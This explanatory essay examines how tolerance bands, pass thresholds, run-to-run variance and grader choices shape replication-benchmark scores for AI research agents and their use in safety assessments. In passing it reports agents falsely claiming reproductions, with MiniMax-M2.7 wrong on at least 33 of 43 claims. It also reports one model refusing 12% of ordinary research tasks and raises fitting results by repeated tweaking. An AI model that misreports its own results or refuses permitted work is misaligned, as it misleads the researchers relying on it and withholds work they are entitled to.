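The band extends one point above and below the reported value. That is less than a fifth of SharpZO's lead over ZIP, and the band excludes both weakened versions from the paper's ablations. Results just inside and just outside each limit both get extra runs, because rerunning only the near failures would give them another chance to pass while leaving lucky passes unchecked.

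Suppose the first ten runs average 78.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard error is 0.6/√10, or 0.19 points, and the average is only 0.18 points above the lower limit, so the reproducer runs ten more. If all twenty average 78.5%, the result counts as reproduced. If they average 78.3% with the same standard deviation, the prediction interval runs from 77.0% to 79.6%. It contains 79.42%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

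If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a faithful reproduction will fall outside the band about 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 point, that rises to about a third, because the reported value varies too. Most of those results will be inconclusive rather than failures. A weakened version that truly averages 78.07% would almost never pass if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and would pass about 6% of the time if it is 1 point.

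The run that scored 77.9% can't be one of the ten, because whoever writes the specification already knows its result.

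## How does the rule change what a replication score says about research capability?

A specification like the one for SharpZO determines whether one result counts as reproduced. A replication score combines many such verdicts, so a rule that is slightly too strict or too loose can change the score substantially. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues counted 73 of 400 attempts (18%) as reproduced. In another 76, the agent ran a faithful pipeline but got a result outside the tolerance. Counting those as reproduced would have raised the rate to 37%.

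### How many near misses were correct runs?

The 37% is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably much closer to 18%. Suppose all 73 passes were correct runs and the rule rejects a share f of correct runs. The number of correct runs it rejected is then 73f/(1 − f). A 5% band has a false-fail rate of 18% if results vary as much as Petrov and Macdonald assumed. Using that rate for f gives 16 wrongly rejected runs and a corrected rate of 22%. For all 76 to be correct, the rule would have to reject 51% of correct runs. A few targets may be that strict, such as a threshold equal to the reported value, but the whole benchmark is very unlikely to be. Many of the 76 also seem to have missed by a wide margin. The grader gave 60 runs a 6, a score mostly for sound experiments whose results clearly miss the target.

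The other 251 attempts would fail at any tolerance, as long as the grader still checks how the agent got its number. In 63 of them the agent rebuilt the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. If the grader checked only the final number, some of these might pass, and the rate could rise above 37%.

The near misses are not spread evenly over the three tiers.

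| Tier | Reproduced | Faithful but outside tolerance | Rate if all of these passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run (code, data and weights released) | 31 of 136 (23%) | 24 | 40% |
| Retrain (no weights) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 37 | 50% |
| Reimplement (no code) | 13 of 132 (10%) | 15 | 21% |

Under RECLAIM's rule, the agents did about equally well whether or not they had to train the model, but under the loosest possible rule, they would have done better when they had to train it. Training adds random variation, so the Retrain tier may well contain more false fails. Under both rules, the agents did worst when they didn't have the authors' code, so that finding doesn't depend on the tolerance.

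Salunkhe and colleagues can't say which near misses were the agent's fault because they have nothing to compare them with. Their cluster seldom matches the hardware and software that a paper's authors used, and no person has run the experiments on it. If a paper reports 80%, the band runs from 76% to 84%, and the agent gets 74%, they can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the different setup lowered the result. Careful human runs on the same machines would supply the comparison.

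| Three human runs on the same machines | Most likely reason for the agent's 74% |
|---|---|
| 79%, 80%, 81% | The agent made a mistake that the grader didn't notice |
| 73%, 74%, 75% | The paper's number is too high, or the new hardware or software lowers the result |
| 73%, 79%, 85% | The experiment varies a lot between runs |

In the second case, one more run on the authors' original set-up would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Only the near misses among the 100 papers would need this extra run. An easier partial check is to compare the four agents' results on the same paper. If two of them ran the experiment separately and both got 74%, a mistake by one agent is less likely, although both may have used the same faulty code from the authors.

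### When a paper has several targets

The more results a run has to match, the more likely it is to fail by chance. This applies to CORE-Bench, where a task can have several questions. If a faithful run has a 95% chance of matching each of ten independent targets, it will match all ten about 60% of the time.

| Chance of passing one target | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
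| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 82% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

The last row uses the same 18% false-fail rate as before. If a benchmark gives credit for each target separately, a run with a 95% chance of passing each one would score 95% on average. If the benchmark allows one miss in ten, the same run would pass 91% of the time. Results from the same trained model tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of passing all ten usually lies between 60% and 95%.

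Wider bands can make up for the compounding, but they also let more faulty reproductions pass. For a faithful run to pass all ten targets 95% of the time, each band has to contain 99.5% of correct results, so it must extend 2.80 standard deviations either side of the true mean instead of 1.96. If a mistake shifts one of the ten results by three standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, the reproduction passes 9% of the time with the narrower bands and 40% with the wider ones.

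*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) reports both the average credit earned and the share of tasks fully reproduced for the same attempts. The benchmark has 93 tasks from papers in physics, chemistry, biology and robotics, with a median of 38 criteria per task. The best of the ten agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available credit on average. It scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks (14%).

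A threshold like this can make progress look sudden. If a task has 38 equally weighted criteria, an agent has to meet at least 35 to score above 90%. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion would succeed 4% of the time. Its success rate would rise to 46% if that chance were 90%, and to 88% if it were 95%, while its average credit would rise only from 80% to 95%.

The choice between average credit and full success can also change which agent is ahead. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Max earned more credit than GLM-5.3 (47% against 41%) but fully reproduced only five tasks, while GLM-5.3 reproduced seven. In RECLAIM's Run tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 papers and Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced nine, but Muse Spark had a higher average mark (5.47 out of 10 against 5.29). These gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, but a developer could still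 quote whichever figure put its own model first.

### Code written, code run, results matched

PaperBench's total score is an average over three types of requirement, so readers can infer little from it about any one type. The table shows the 2025 results from Starace and colleagues, in percentages, for two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Who did the work | Code looks correct | Code ran | Results matched | Total |
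|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, free to stop early | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop early | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o1, made to use all 12 hours | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, made to use 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| People, best of three attempts, on three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

The o1 agent in the third row got almost a quarter of the marks while matching essentially none of the results. Someone who read "24.4% on a replication benchmark" could easily think the agent had reproduced about one paper in four. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, although the benchmark allowed 12 hours, so most of them probably ran little of the original experiments.

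Only 566 of the 8,316 requirements (7%) concern results, and some of those require only a trend. Each requirement has its own weight, so the share of marks for results isn't 7%. The grader was least reliable on code requirements, which earned the agents most of their marks. Its F1 score against human graders was 0.72 on code and 0.94 on results.

The people in the last row of the table had machine learning doctorates or were working towards one, could use AI assistants, and spent 48 hours on each paper. They still matched only 8.9% of the results. A score near zero on this part therefore reflects the difficulty of the task in the time allowed as much as the agents' ability. On the same three papers, o1's total score was 26.6%.

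A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, runs nothing and grades only whether the code looks correct. The o1 agent scored 43.4% on it. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions, so the code-only score accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full score. They also fitted a line that predicts the full score as 5 points plus 0.45 times the code-only score. The line fits o1's average, but it predicts a full score of only 50% for an agent with perfect code. An agent that also knew how to run its code should do much better, so the line shouldn't be used to predict the scores of stronger models.

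The closest recent figures come from PaperBenchX, which divides its criteria into modelling, execution and validation. Validation covers the analysis of the output and whether the numbers support the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% on modelling, 69% on execution and 53% on validation. Running the experiment was the main obstacle for o1 but not for GPT-6 Astra, although the two models' benchmarks cover different fields, so the figures don't form a trend.

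The agents still did worst at matching the result. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 (17%) passed the threshold for a full reproduction. On a task about a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution and 42% for validation. Wu and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to wrong physical settings, a wrongly built mechanism or errors in extracting the result.

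### What an agent shows by passing

| Rule | What success normally takes | How an agent could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Result inside a narrow band | Following the paper closely and finding the bugs that shift the number | A lucky seed, or repeated changes until the number fits |
| Same trend as the paper | Building the method and its baseline and comparing them fairly | A badly tuned baseline, or chance |
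| Small or toy run | Installing, adapting and running an experiment | Choosing a size at which the claim faces no real test |
| Code that looks correct | Turning a written description into a program | Code that would crash or give wrong results |

A narrow band is the best test of debugging because many bugs move a result by only a few points, but it is also the rule that makes a faithful run's score depend most on luck. An agent that is good at building comparisons but careless about details could score well when judged on trends and badly when judged on narrow bands. A toy run requires even less skill, which helps justify the ICML challenge giving it half the points of a full reproduction.

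What a replication score measures depends as much on what the agent is given as on the matching rule. Of RECLAIM's 73 successes, 58 came from running the paper's own main program, compared with 160 of the 299 failed attempts for which Salunkhe and colleagues have a record. The overall score therefore largely measures the ability to get other people's code working on a new machine. That skill is useful and takes up a lot of researchers' time, but it is different from building a method from a description. Memory may also raise the score, because all four agents came out after the papers and may have trained on the released code, and the grader would count a remembered fix as a success.

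*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduces Replica, a benchmark that gives every agent 60 minutes on one GPU. The agent usually has to shrink the experiment to fit, so its score also depends on how well it chooses what to cut. The paper suggests that agents do worse on recent papers partly because those use more computing power, which makes a good reduction harder to find. An agent could write excellent code and still score badly because it cut the wrong part.

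None of these rules tests whether an agent can choose a question worth asking, because the paper being reproduced already supplies the question, a method that apparently works and, in most cases, the answer. Starace and colleagues argue that a high PaperBench score would suggest a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended machine learning research. That seems fair for the engineering part of research. But a replication score is weak evidence, under any tolerance, of how well an agent chooses problems or decides to abandon a failing idea.

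### Can the agent tell whether it succeeded?

A researcher who hands an experiment to an agent needs to know whether to believe the result. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust. In RECLAIM, each agent had to end with its own verdict, and 359 attempts produced one that the benchmark's software could read.

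The agents claimed 128 reproductions and the grader counted 73, but that gap understates the agents' errors because they missed some successes as well as claiming false ones. At least 33 of MiniMax-M2.7's 43 claims were wrong. Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together claimed 66 reproductions, while the grader counted 36, so at least 30 of their claims were also wrong. At most 65 of the 128 claims, about half, were therefore right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to claim at least eight of its 27 successes, though it may have returned no readable verdict on some of them.

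If the benchmark had used the agents' own verdicts, the overall rate would have been 32% instead of 18%. MiniMax-M2.7 would have scored 43% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 19%, reversing their order. The grader also makes mistakes, but it agreed with human graders far too often for its errors to explain a gap this large.

The usual replication score doesn't measure this kind of judgment, because an outside grader decides which reproductions succeeded. A second score could measure it by reporting the share of an agent's claimed reproductions that the grader confirms. For MiniMax-M2.7, that share is at most 10 in 43, or 23%. A person using the model would have to recheck every claimed reproduction, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

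### The same agent on another day

Each RECLAIM agent tried each paper once, but a second attempt may end differently because a small early difference can lead the agent to a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting ten times each on the full set, for 60,000 attempts in total.

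The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and batching affect these scores as they do language models' scores on mathematics tests. A gain of two or three points between single runs may therefore be due to chance alone.

RECLAIM has 100 papers instead of 500 tasks, so its scores should vary more. If a single run over 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in this study, the standard deviation for a run over 100 equally unpredictable tasks is about 3.4 points. The difference between two agents' scores then has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads Muse Spark 1.2 by less than that, 27% to 23%. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore decline to rank agents with close scores within a tier.

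In PaperBench, three attempts by the same o1 agent to replicate one paper, about adapting image models with masks, scored 45%, 23% and 10%. Averaging over 20 papers evens out most of this variation, and o1's average score of 13.2% had a standard error of only 0.3 points. A claim that an agent can or can't reproduce a particular paper should therefore be based on several attempts.

Once there are several attempts, someone has to decide how to combine them. Bjarnason and colleagues use three figures:

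- Pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent has the same probability p of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and its pass^k is pᵏ. With p = 30% and five attempts, pass@k is 83% and pass^k is 0.2%. An agent that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 30% on both. Real agents fall between these two cases. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five, and 15.5% on all five.

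*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation for the same purpose. This is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. It is 1 for the agent that always solves the same 30% of tasks and 0 for the one with a 30% chance of solving each task.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure if someone can recognize the successful attempt, for example by running a reliable test. Choosing the reproduction attempt closest to the published number rewards luck, just as keeping the best of several runs does, so the published number is not a reliable test even though it may seem like one.

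### Replication scores in safety assessments

AI developers test whether their models can do AI research because a model that could do it well might speed up the development of more capable models. Starace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, proposed PaperBench as a measure for three safety policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

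OpenAI has since used PaperBench in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 lists it under "AI Self-Improvement", next to three other tests. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model from the same month, lists a version called "Paperbench-10 (n=10)". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

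The name PaperBench implies a matching rule, since the benchmark's rubrics define what counts as a match for each paper. The name of a ten-paper version doesn't identify the papers, and the selection can change the score substantially. For the o1 agent that scored 24.4% over all 20 papers, the ten on which it did best average 33% and the other ten 16%. Ten papers chosen at random would typically give a score within two or three points of the full one, but builders may prefer some papers for practical reasons, such as smaller datasets. A verdict like "below High" doesn't identify a matching rule, so a reader has to look for it in the individual tests.

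A false fail is more dangerous in a safety assessment than in most other uses, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model reproduces half of a set of papers. If a model reproduces 55% of them but the grading rule rejects 18% of correct runs, the model scores 45% and the developer doesn't add the safeguards. An error of about this size occurred on CORE-Bench, where correcting the grading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%.

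In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. A strict tolerance undermines that aim because it lowers the score for reasons unrelated to what the model can do. An assessor who wants an upper bound should also count the faithful near misses, or at least report the score with and without them. For RECLAIM, that would mean reporting both 18% and 37%. A company that wants to claim its model can replace research engineers should quote the lower figure.

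### What a score has to disclose

Two replication scores are comparable only if readers can see how each one came about. Anyone who publishes a score should state:

- which papers the test includes, how many targets each paper has, and who chose them and when
- the matching rule for each kind of target, including the width of any tolerance and the quantity it applies to
- how the verdicts combine into one figure, with separate results for writing code, running it and matching results where the test covers all three
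- what the agent received. RECLAIM gave agents the value they had to match. PaperBenchX let them see the values in the paper but hid the tolerances
- the limits on time and hardware, and whether the agent could shrink the experiment
- the number of attempts per paper and whether the score is their average or their best
- the scaffold and the model's settings. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 by 21.0% to 13.2% when agents could stop early and lost by 16.1% to 24.4% when they couldn't
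- the treatment of missing and refused attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the PaperBenchX tasks, and Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's attempts instead, so Fable's score of 58% is partly another model's work
- the grader and how often it agrees with people. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every PaperBenchX attempt, including its own
- how people score under the same rule and limits

Publishing the reported value, the new value and the grader's reasons for every attempt is even more useful, because readers who disagree with the tolerance can then apply their own without repeating the runs. Salunkhe and colleagues have released the graded transcripts of RECLAIM, so anyone can work out how many of the 76 near misses would pass with a 10% tolerance and how many of the 73 successes would still pass with a 2% tolerance.
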